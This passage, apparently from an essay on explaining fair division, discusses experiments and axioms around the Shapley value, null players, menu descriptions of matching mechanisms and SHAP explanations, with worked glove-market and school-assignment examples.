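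To test whether an explanation changes people's principles, an experimenter could have them divide money in one game, read an explanation of the Shapley value, and then divide money in a new game with a null player. If payments to null players fell relative to a group that read nothing, that would show the explanation had changed behaviour. If payments stayed the same but people rated the Shapley value higher, the explanation would have produced only agreement with a particular result.

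### Discussion and control

People sometimes care more about taking part in a decision than about hearing the reasons for it. Lee and Baykal (2017) compared Spliddit's divisions with ones that groups reached through discussion, and participants judged the latter fairer. Hosseini interprets this as an effect of agency and group deliberation.

Lee and colleagues (2019) tested explanations and control in the same setting. Participants considered a division fairer when they could adjust it, but explanations alone did not raise perceived fairness. According to Hosseini, a sense of control increased satisfaction even when people made the changes as a group, and even though the divisions already met a recognised fairness condition, envy-freeness up to one good.

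These results suggest that explaining a guarantee is not enough to make people content with an outcome. But the guarantee explained here, envy-freeness up to one good, is a weak one. Participants in the pirate experiment judged divisions that met only this condition much less fair than envy-free ones. An explanation based on a stronger condition might work better.

Control over a division could make it seem fairer to people for several reasons. Members of a group know things that their reports to an algorithm leave out, such as who drove everyone to the airport, and can adjust the division to account for these things. They may also use their control to make the shares more equal, which people usually want. Or they may value a result more because they helped to produce it, which is known as the Ikea effect.

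An experimenter could separate these reasons by letting one group adjust a division and then showing the result to people in the same position who had no control over it. If those people also considered it fairer than the original, the adjustments would have improved the division itself. If only the people who made the changes thought so, the effect would come from taking part.

People can also notice a procedure's guarantee by using the procedure, without any explanation. Hosseini reports that participants in Kyropoulou and colleagues' cake-cutting experiment saw envy-free procedures as fairer than procedures that were only proportional. Some of the difference may be due to larger shares, because the envy-free procedures included the two-person ones, which gave each person more.

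### Describing procedures that reward honesty

Economists have run more precise tests with strategy-proof procedures, where the right action is known because honesty is a dominant strategy. People still often misreport. An explanation of why honesty is safe should therefore change both what people know and what they do, and experimenters can measure the two separately.

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, study two widely used procedures for assigning applicants to institutions such as schools. In one of them, deferred acceptance, each applicant first applies to their favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the others, who apply to the next school on their lists. The places become final when no rejected applicant has another school to try.

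Suppose three applicants compete for three schools with one place each.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's preferences | North | South | West |
| Ben's preferences | North | South | West |
| Cal's preferences | South | North | West |
| North's priorities | Cal | Ana | Ben |
| South's priorities | Ana | Ben | Cal |
| West's priorities | Ana | Ben | Cal |

Ana and Ben apply to North, which keeps Ana. Ben then applies to South and displaces Cal, who applies to North and displaces Ana. Ana then applies to South and displaces Ben, who goes to West. Ana ends up at South, Ben at West and Cal at North.

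Ana did not risk losing South by applying to North first, because the place Ben got at South in the meantime was provisional. But this one example does not show that honesty is safe for every set of preferences and priorities, and the general proof is technical.

Gonczarowski and colleagues propose a "menu description", which presents the same procedure from Ana's point of view.

1. Run the procedure without Ana, and let the schools make offers to the applicants. North gets Cal, South gets Ben, and West gets no one.
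2. Put on Ana's menu every school that ranks her above the applicant it got, as well as any school that got no one. North ranks Cal above her, so her menu is South and West.
3. Give Ana the school she ranked highest on this menu, which is South.

The result for Ana is the same, but now it is easy to see why she should be honest. Her own list is not used in the first two steps, so she cannot change the menu, and a false list can only get her a school she likes less.

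Neither procedure can generally be made obviously strategy-proof in Li's sense by turning it into a sequence of decisions. A menu description makes honesty obviously best for one applicant at a time without changing the procedure. Spliddit's room-by-room text resembles a menu description, but its prices depend partly on the tenant's own report, so it does not show that honesty was her best strategy.

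### Understanding without much change in behaviour

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) tested five conditions on 542 participants. Two groups learned how deferred acceptance works, one from the traditional description and one from the full menu description. Two others read only about strategy-proofness, one in a textbook style and one in a shortened menu version that left out how the procedure constructs the menu. The fifth group, the benchmark, received none of this information.

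Many participants learned to calculate the outcomes of deferred acceptance, including those who received the more complicated menu description. But they could do this without understanding that honesty was safe. On tests of that understanding, participants scored about equally well with either full description. Those who received the shortened menu description scored significantly better than participants in every other condition, although it taught them nothing about how to calculate outcomes.

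This has a parallel in dividing money. A participant who can add up X-SHAP's sub-games knows how to calculate a Shapley value, but may not know which principle justifies paying that amount. Fairness ratings do not test either kind of knowledge.

The descriptions had only small average effects on behaviour. But participants whose understanding of strategy-proofness exceeded a certain level reported honestly at very high rates, so the average effect may be small because a better description moves only some people past that level. For example, suppose people above it are honest 95% of the time and people below it 60% of the time. If a description increases the share above it from 30% to 40%, overall honesty rises only from 70.5% to 74%.

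That example assumes that understanding causes honesty. The researchers assigned descriptions at random, but not levels of understanding. People who do well on the tests may also be more careful or better at arithmetic, and might have reported honestly even without understanding.

*Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler* (Katuščák and Kittsteiner, 2025) reports a clearer change in behaviour in an experiment with top trading cycles, the other procedure that Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas study. Each applicant points to their favourite position, and each position points to its highest-priority applicant. Whenever the arrows form a loop, each applicant in it gets the position they are pointing to and leaves, and the rest start again with the remaining positions.

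Katuščák and Kittsteiner's description emphasises that applicants get their favourite among the feasible positions and that only other people's reports determine which positions are feasible. It increased honest reporting, especially among people who were good with numbers. The two experiments used different procedures and different texts, so we cannot tell why one description changed behaviour more than the other.

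The difference between numerate and less numerate people matters because one argument for strategy-proof procedures is that they protect people who are bad at strategy. If a new description mainly helps numerate people, average honesty could rise while the gap between the two groups widens.

Framing can also help in auctions. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas cite a 2022 experiment in which Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch described a sealed-bid auction as if the price were rising step by step. The rules stayed the same, but the description helped convey that honest bidding was safe.

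### What a description can hide

A description that makes one property clear may obscure another. Ana can see from her menu description why she should be honest, but not why the procedure never gives two people the same place. Ben would read a separate description with its own hypothetical assignment, in which others may receive schools they do not actually get. The traditional description makes it clear that each place goes to only one person, but not that honesty is safe.

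For top trading cycles, a small change to the traditional description solves the problem. The order in which the loops leave does not affect the result, so a description can remove the reader's own loop only once no other loops remain. By then, other people's reports have determined which positions are left, and the reader gets their favourite of these. The description can then continue until everyone has a position.

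Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that no similarly small change works for deferred acceptance. A description that stays close to the traditional one and also contains the menu step would need about as much record-keeping as tracking a separate complete assignment for each applicant at the same time, or about 100 provisional assignments instead of one when there are 100 applicants. The researchers suggest giving people a full description with a short summary of the reasons to be honest.

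The shortened version of X-SHAP's explanation would involve a similar trade-off. It would make a player's own amount easy to check but hide how everyone's payments add up. Gonczarowski and colleagues suggest that future work could look for descriptions that make fairness clear, but the descriptions in their experiment covered only the procedure and its reward for honesty.

### Trials on machine decisions

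Someone who uses SHAP to understand a machine-learning model has a different task from someone who receives a share of money. A loan officer needs to know how the model uses income, whether or not she agrees that income deserves 40 points of credit. A useful trial would test whether SHAP's credits help her predict what the model does when income changes, or notice the model's mistakes.

Lundberg and Lee's experiments showed that SHAP matches people's intuitions about credit in small cases, but did not test whether SHAP's credits help people understand an unfamiliar model.

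Agreement could even be harmful. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue that SHAP scores as currently defined can mislead the people who use them to make decisions, and propose a new definition. If they are right, a presentation that increases users' trust in the current scores could lead to worse decisions, even though a trial measuring only trust or satisfaction would show an improvement.

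Trials could also help researchers choose between methods when the axioms don't settle the choice. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) says the relevance of the Shapley axioms to models is debatable and discusses two wider families of divisions, the Weber set and the Harsanyi set. The Shapley value averages what each feature adds over all the orders in which features can be added, weighting every order equally. The Weber set contains all the divisions that can be produced by weighting the orders in any way.

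In Lundberg and Lee's sickness example, fever or cough alone gives a score of 5, and both together give 2. The Shapley value credits each symptom with 1. If fever always comes first, it gets 5 and cough gets −3, an allocation that is also in the Weber set. The credits of 5 and −3 might help a doctor see that a cough lowers the score of a patient who already has a fever. Credits of 1 and 1 might lead her to expect that removing the cough would lower the score to 1, but it would raise the score to 5. An experimenter could test this by showing doctors one pair of credits and asking them to predict the score without the cough.

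Many trials instead measure how people feel about a decision. *Who Made That Decision and Why?* (2024) found that people perceived decisions as less fair and less comprehensible when they knew an AI system had made them. Explanations based on cases, certification or sensitivity to changes could narrow this gap, and might eliminate it. A certificate can reassure people about a system without showing how it reached a particular decision, so they may find the decision more comprehensible without being any better able to predict the next one.

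Hosseini describes a 2018 study by Lee in which people judged algorithms as fair as human managers at mechanical tasks such as processing data, but less fair at tasks that required human skills and subjective judgement. Dividing a joint gain could fall into either group. People may accept a computer's calculation of each musician's marginal contributions but still want a person to decide whether a musician who added nothing should be paid.

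## Proposals to replace the axioms people reject

Most people who divide other people's earnings pay null players something, so many listeners will object to an explanation in which null players get nothing. Nizri and colleagues keep the Shapley value and try to make it more persuasive. d'Eon and Larson would test which axioms people respect and keep those. Hosseini wants researchers to study which outcomes people perceive as fair and develop new axioms from the findings.

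### Keeping the axioms

Nizri and colleagues grant that the Shapley value may seem unfair in the $12 glove market, where it gives $8 to Rita, who owns the only right glove, and $2 each to Leo and Lena. But any other division would violate at least one of the four Shapley axioms, so they conclude that it is desirable to increase people's acceptance of the Shapley division.

That argument works only for someone who wants to keep all four axioms. Someone who would pay a null player can reply that she means to violate one of them. She has little opportunity to say so in X-SHAP, because it doesn't present the axioms as premises a reasonable person might reject.

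### Keeping the axioms people respect

D'Eon and Larson's approach requires data on people's opinions, from experiments or real decisions, and a way to measure how often and how badly those opinions violate each axiom. In their data, people's opinions largely satisfied symmetry and local monotonicity.

In the glove market, symmetry gives Leo and Lena equal amounts, and local monotonicity gives Rita at least as much as either of them, because she never adds less to a group than they do. If the payments add up to $12 and nobody pays in, Rita can get anything from $4 to $12. Equal division, the Shapley value and the core are all in this range. The two axioms exclude a division such as $6, $4 and $2, but they allow Rita to get either $4 or $8.

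d’Eon and Larson accept this limitation because people disagree about which outcomes are fair, so no single prediction could match them all. A range may be enough when a person makes the final choice, or when a small group wants a starting point for discussion. They also cite work on kidney exchange by Freedman and colleagues, who used public opinion only to break ties between equally feasible outcomes. A payroll system, however, has to pay each person an exact amount.

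The axioms people still accept also make simple explanations, because each one concerns a single outcome. A mediator can tell Leo that he and Lena get the same because they add the same, and that Rita gets at least as much because she never adds less than they do. Leo would then know why Rita can't get less than he does, but not why she gets $8 instead of $5.

### The glove market with a share for null players

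A mediator who needs an exact amount could keep additivity and estimate how much people want to pay null players. The average divider in the Quiz treatment of de Clippel and Rozen put a weight of about 0.37 on the Shapley value, which gives

0.37 × (8, 2, 2) + 0.63 × (4, 4, 4) = (5.48, 3.26, 3.26).

X-SHAP's sub-games still add up to this division if null players get the same share in each of them.

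| Sub-game | Rita | Leo | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| +12, needs Rita and Leo | 4.74 | 4.74 | 2.52 |
| +12, needs Rita and Lena | 4.74 | 2.52 | 4.74 |
| −12, needs all three | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Sum | 5.48 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The mediator can explain the first row as a tax. Rita and Leo earn $6 each, and each puts 63% of it, or $3.78, into a common pot. All three players split the $7.56 equally, so each gets $2.52 from the pot. Casajus interprets a class of division rules as taxes of this kind on the Shapley payments in these simple games.

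With the tax, the listener has to accept the null player axiom only as a description of what each player earned before the tax, and the tax represents solidarity. Someone who wants to pay Lena may readily agree that she earned nothing in the first sub-game.

The dividers faced this market with $40 instead of $12. Scaled down to $12, their average choices in the Quiz treatment were $5.31 for Rita's position and $3.43 and $3.26 for the other two. The match is close, but the weight was estimated partly from this game, so this is not an independent test.

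The tax rate is harder to defend than the sub-games, because no axiom requires 63%. With the weight of 0.613 from the Vignettes treatment, Rita would get $6.45 and the others $2.77 each. Rita could reasonably object to losing $2.52 because of the students' average choice, especially when few of them chose that rate themselves.

### When people also violate additivity

If the listener's judgements are not additive, the sub-game method fails whatever share the null players receive. Some participants in d'Eon and Larson's experiments seemed to divide money in proportion to what the players earn alone. Someone who does this gives player A 40 of the 60 in the game Sum30 but only 30 in Sum60, although the two games differ only in solo earnings.

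Subtracting one game from the other leaves a game in which each player earns 10 alone and every larger group earns nothing. This game can be broken down into seven sub-games.

| Sub-games | Number | Amount in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need one player | 3 | +10 | +30 |
| Need two players | 3 | −20 | −60 |
| Need all three players | 1 | +30 | +30 |

All three players are in the same position across the seven sub-games, and the amounts add up to zero, so each player gets zero in total whatever fixed share the mediator gives null players. The explanation must therefore arrive at the same division in Sum60 as in Sum30. A mediator could adjust the shares to match the woman's choice in one game, but would then be wrong about the other.

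Average judgements are easier to reproduce. D'Eon and colleagues fitted an additive formula with two weights to their averages. A sum of sub-games can match this formula if the null players' share depends on how many players the sub-game needs. With the fitted weights, a null player gets $2.20 of $12 when one player earns the money alone, and $3 when two players have to work together. But the formula fitted few individuals well, so most people who hear the explanation would still disagree with its result.

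### Axioms weaker than the null player axiom

Theorists have looked for conditions that allow payments to null players but limit them. Casajus and Huettner (2013), in *Null players, solidarity, and the egalitarian Shapley values*, require only that a null player gets a non-negative amount whenever the group's total is non-negative.

This seemingly mild requirement has a strong consequence when combined with additivity. Suppose Lena adds nothing in either of two $12 games. Rita earns the money alone in the first game and needs Leo in the second. If we subtract the second game from the first, Lena is still a null player and the total is zero, so she must get at least zero. The same is true if we subtract the first from the second. By additivity, her payments in these two difference games are the same number with opposite signs, so both are zero. Lena must therefore get the same payment in both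 $12 games.

Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) make this consequence an axiom in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*. Under null player neutrality, adding a game in which a player is null may change that player's payment, but the change can depend only on the added game's total, not on how the other players earn it. Together with efficiency, symmetry and linearity (additivity plus a scaling condition), the axiom allows every weighted combination of the Shapley value and equal division.

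Casajus and Huettner's axiom rules out the combinations that charge null players money. They also replace symmetry with a stronger condition, the local monotonicity that d'Eon and Larson tested. This rules out combinations that pay players less for being more productive, and leaves exactly the egalitarian Shapley values.

People may not be neutral in this sense. The formula fitted by d'Eon and colleagues gives a null player $2.20 in one $12 game and $3 in another, which violates the axiom. A more direct test would compare the four games with a null player in d'Eon and Larson's second experiment. The total was 60 in each, so neutrality predicts the same payment to the null player in all four, while the fitted formula implies payments between 11 and about 13.7. But the formula's predictions were off by up to 4 in that experiment, so this difference is too small to show whether people are neutral.

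van den Brink, Funaki and Ju (2011) arrive at the same family of rules through weak monotonicity. This axiom requires that a player's payment does not fall if neither the group's total nor any of the player's marginal contributions falls. They assumed linearity as well, but Casajus and Huettner (2014), in *Weakly monotonic solutions for cooperative games*, proved that efficiency, symmetry and weak monotonicity are enough. A mediator who uses this result does not have to ask anyone to accept additivity.

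Additivity still follows from the three premises, so a person whose judgements are not additive must reject at least one of them. Suppose A and C each add 30 to any group they join, B adds nothing, and the total is 60. Then B learns to earn 30 alone and 60 with A, while B and C together still earn 30 and all three still earn 60. A still adds 30 to every group. Weak monotonicity therefore requires A's payment to stay the same, but someone who divides in proportion to solo earnings would cut it from 30 to 20.

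*Combining the Shapley value and the equal division solution* (van den Brink and Funaki, 2025) surveys both the axioms behind these compromises and procedures that lead self-interested players to them.

### Measuring which axiom fails

Researchers who want to replace an axiom need to know how much of the disagreement it causes. Aguiar, Pongou and Tondji (2017), in *A Non-Parametric Approach to Testing the Axioms of the Shapley Value*, measure how far a set of payments is from the Shapley value and divide the squared distance into parts:

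squared distance = symmetry part + efficiency part + marginality part.

They call strong monotonicity "marginality". In a hypothetical example, a divider in the glove market gives Rita $6, Leo $3 and Lena $2, and leaves $1 unspent. The method corrects one failure at a time.

| Step | Rita | Leo | Lena | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual payments | 6 | 3 | 2 | |
| Give interchangeable players their average | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
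| Share the unspent $1 equally | 6.33 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0.33 |
| Move to the Shapley value | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4.17 |

The three changes add up to 5, the squared distance between the first row and the last. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because each correction is at right angles to the others. In this example, marginality accounts for 83% of that total.

Aguiar and colleagues also split the marginality part in two. They take any money away from null players, share it among the others, and attribute the remaining distance to additivity. The two parts can overlap, so they don't always sum to the whole. They can also mislead a researcher who sees only one game. For example, the mix with a weight of 0.37 satisfies additivity and violates only the null player axiom, but its score depends on the game.

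| Game | Payments under the mix | Shapley value | Null player part | Additivity part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glove market | 5.48, 3.26, 3.26 | 8, 2, 2 | 0 | 9.53 |
| Needs only Rita and Leo | 4.74, 4.74, 2.52 | 6, 6, 0 | 9.53 | 0 |

The glove market has no null player, so the method attributes the whole distance there to additivity. Aguiar and colleagues allow for this by concluding that a rule violates additivity only when the rule satisfies the other three axioms. A single game can't establish that a rule satisfies them, since it may satisfy an axiom in one game and violate it in another. To find out which axiom a person rejects, a researcher needs that person's choices in several games, including some with null players.

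### Whether common opinion has authority

Aguiar and colleagues measure unfairness by distance from the Shapley value. In one of their examples, scaled up to $100, two partners earn that amount if at least one of them works. A contract pays the first partner $75 for working and gives the second the rest. If both work, they are interchangeable, so the $75 and $25 split violates symmetry. If only the first works, the second is a null player who gets $25, which violates marginality. The distance is the same in both cases, so they attribute half of the contract's unfairness to each axiom.

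Many impartial dividers would disagree about the second case, because they want to pay null players. D'Eon and Larson take a consistent gap between people's choices and the Shapley value as a sign that its axioms do not capture social norms. The same gap can therefore be evidence against the payments or against the axioms, and no measurement can show which interpretation is right.

Theorists usually defend an axiom by saying that it seems reasonable. If that counts as evidence, so does the widespread judgement that a particular null player should get something. Some arguments for this judgement also don't depend on its popularity. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues note that in John Rawls's theory of justice, the claims of the least advantaged should not depend on what they produce. Other theories base a person's share on need or on membership of the group. Applied to a whole economy, the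 null player axiom could justify excluding unemployed people from social security.

But some of the choices in the experiments look like mistakes, such as choosing equal shares more often when the total was divisible by three. People's attention to solo earnings is harder to classify, since it could be a shortcut or reflect a considered view about skill and effort.

An experimenter could separate these possibilities by showing people Sum30 and Sum60 side by side, along with their own two divisions, and pointing out that only the solo earnings differ. Those who then choose the same division for both games were probably making a mistake by their own standards. Those who keep their original choices have a view that conflicts with additivity, and a good explanation should address that view instead of treating it as confusion.

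The average of people's considered opinions may be an opinion that few of them hold. Most dividers in the first game of the Quiz treatment gave the null player either nothing or an equal share. A payment halfway between these may be a good compromise, but the data do not show that people believe it is the right amount. A mediator who uses the average therefore needs a reason to compromise between the opinions, in addition to a survey of them.

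Hosseini argues that axioms should match people's values, be acceptable to the people affected, and let individuals verify the result. He also calls for a hierarchy of axioms, because people seem to rank them. One of his examples shows what could go wrong if designers aimed only at perceived fairness. Three people value four goods as follows.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
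| Person 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Person 2 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 6 |

In one example, three people take turns choosing from four goods, and person 1 chooses both first and last. Person 1 gets goods 3 and 1, person 2 gets good 4, and person 3 gets good 2. If persons 1 and 2 exchanged goods 3 and 4, person 1 would be just as well off and person 2 would gain a point. Hosseini suggests that people may still see the result of taking turns as fairer than a more efficient division, because the procedure was fair. A designer who maximised perceived fairness might then leave person 2 worse off without benefiting anyone else. Telling everyone about the possible exchange could change their opinion, so perceived fairness depends partly on what people know.

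### Justifying an outcome or selling it

An explanation can raise acceptance without giving people a good reason to accept. It would be a sign of this if an equally neat explanation for a different outcome worked just as well. Equal division has an equally neat explanation, which uses the axiom that a nullifying player, someone whose presence reduces every group's earnings to zero, gets nothing. This seems at least as reasonable as giving nothing to a null player, who does no harm.

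The mediator now splits the glove market into sub-games in which only one exact coalition earns anything.

| Sub-game | Reason for the division | Rita | Leo | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Rita and Leo as a pair earn 12 | Lena's presence reduces earnings to zero, and the others share a total of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Rita and Lena as a pair earn 12 | Leo's presence reduces earnings to zero, and the others share a total of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
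| Only all three together earn 12 | All three are interchangeable | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues cite van den Brink's 2007 proof that efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the nullifying player axiom together always lead to equal division. Nizri and colleagues showed some participants sub-games of this kind, but with each one's Shapley value.

A mediator could therefore give Rita $8 or $4 and justify either amount with a plausible axiom and correct arithmetic. If both explanations raised fairness ratings, the increase could not show which division was fair. Rita could judge better if she saw both arguments and could compare the axioms on which they differ.

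Abramowitz and Mattei give a more formal test, in which a decision combines a case, a rule and an outcome. A decision is transparent to a person if they have enough information to check whether it obeys the axiom they care about. A statement is deceptive if it implies a different case, rule or outcome from the real one. The deception is material if the difference changes whether the decision obeys that person's axiom.

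Trying to please as many people as possible can lead to deception. Suppose a mediator always uses the rule that most of the players prefer. In the glove market, Leo and Lena outvote Rita, and the mediator divides the money equally. In a market where only Rita and Leo are productive, they outvote Lena, and the mediator uses the Shapley value. If the mediator tells Lena in the first market that the rule is equal division, her payment is correct but the statement is false, because the mediator actually follows the majority. The deception is material if she accepted the $4 because she wanted equal division to apply in every market, including those where she adds nothing.

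Nizri and colleagues point out that if X-SHAP added sub-games until the user was convinced, it would have to start with the strongest evidence. A user who stopped early might then never see the sub-game that takes $4 from each player, which is probably the hardest to accept. Nizri and colleagues also suggest letting users request particular sub-games. A doubtful user could then look for the weakest step, so her acceptance would be better evidence that she agreed with the argument.

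Privacy can limit what a designer can show people who are dividing goods. Hosseini points out that a person can verify that a division is envy-free only by seeing what everyone else received. Hiding a few goods can make a division seem fairer, but it prevents this check. He suggests that each person could inspect a few randomly chosen bundles. This would give her some evidence about the bundles she cannot see, but she might still envy one of them if she saw it.
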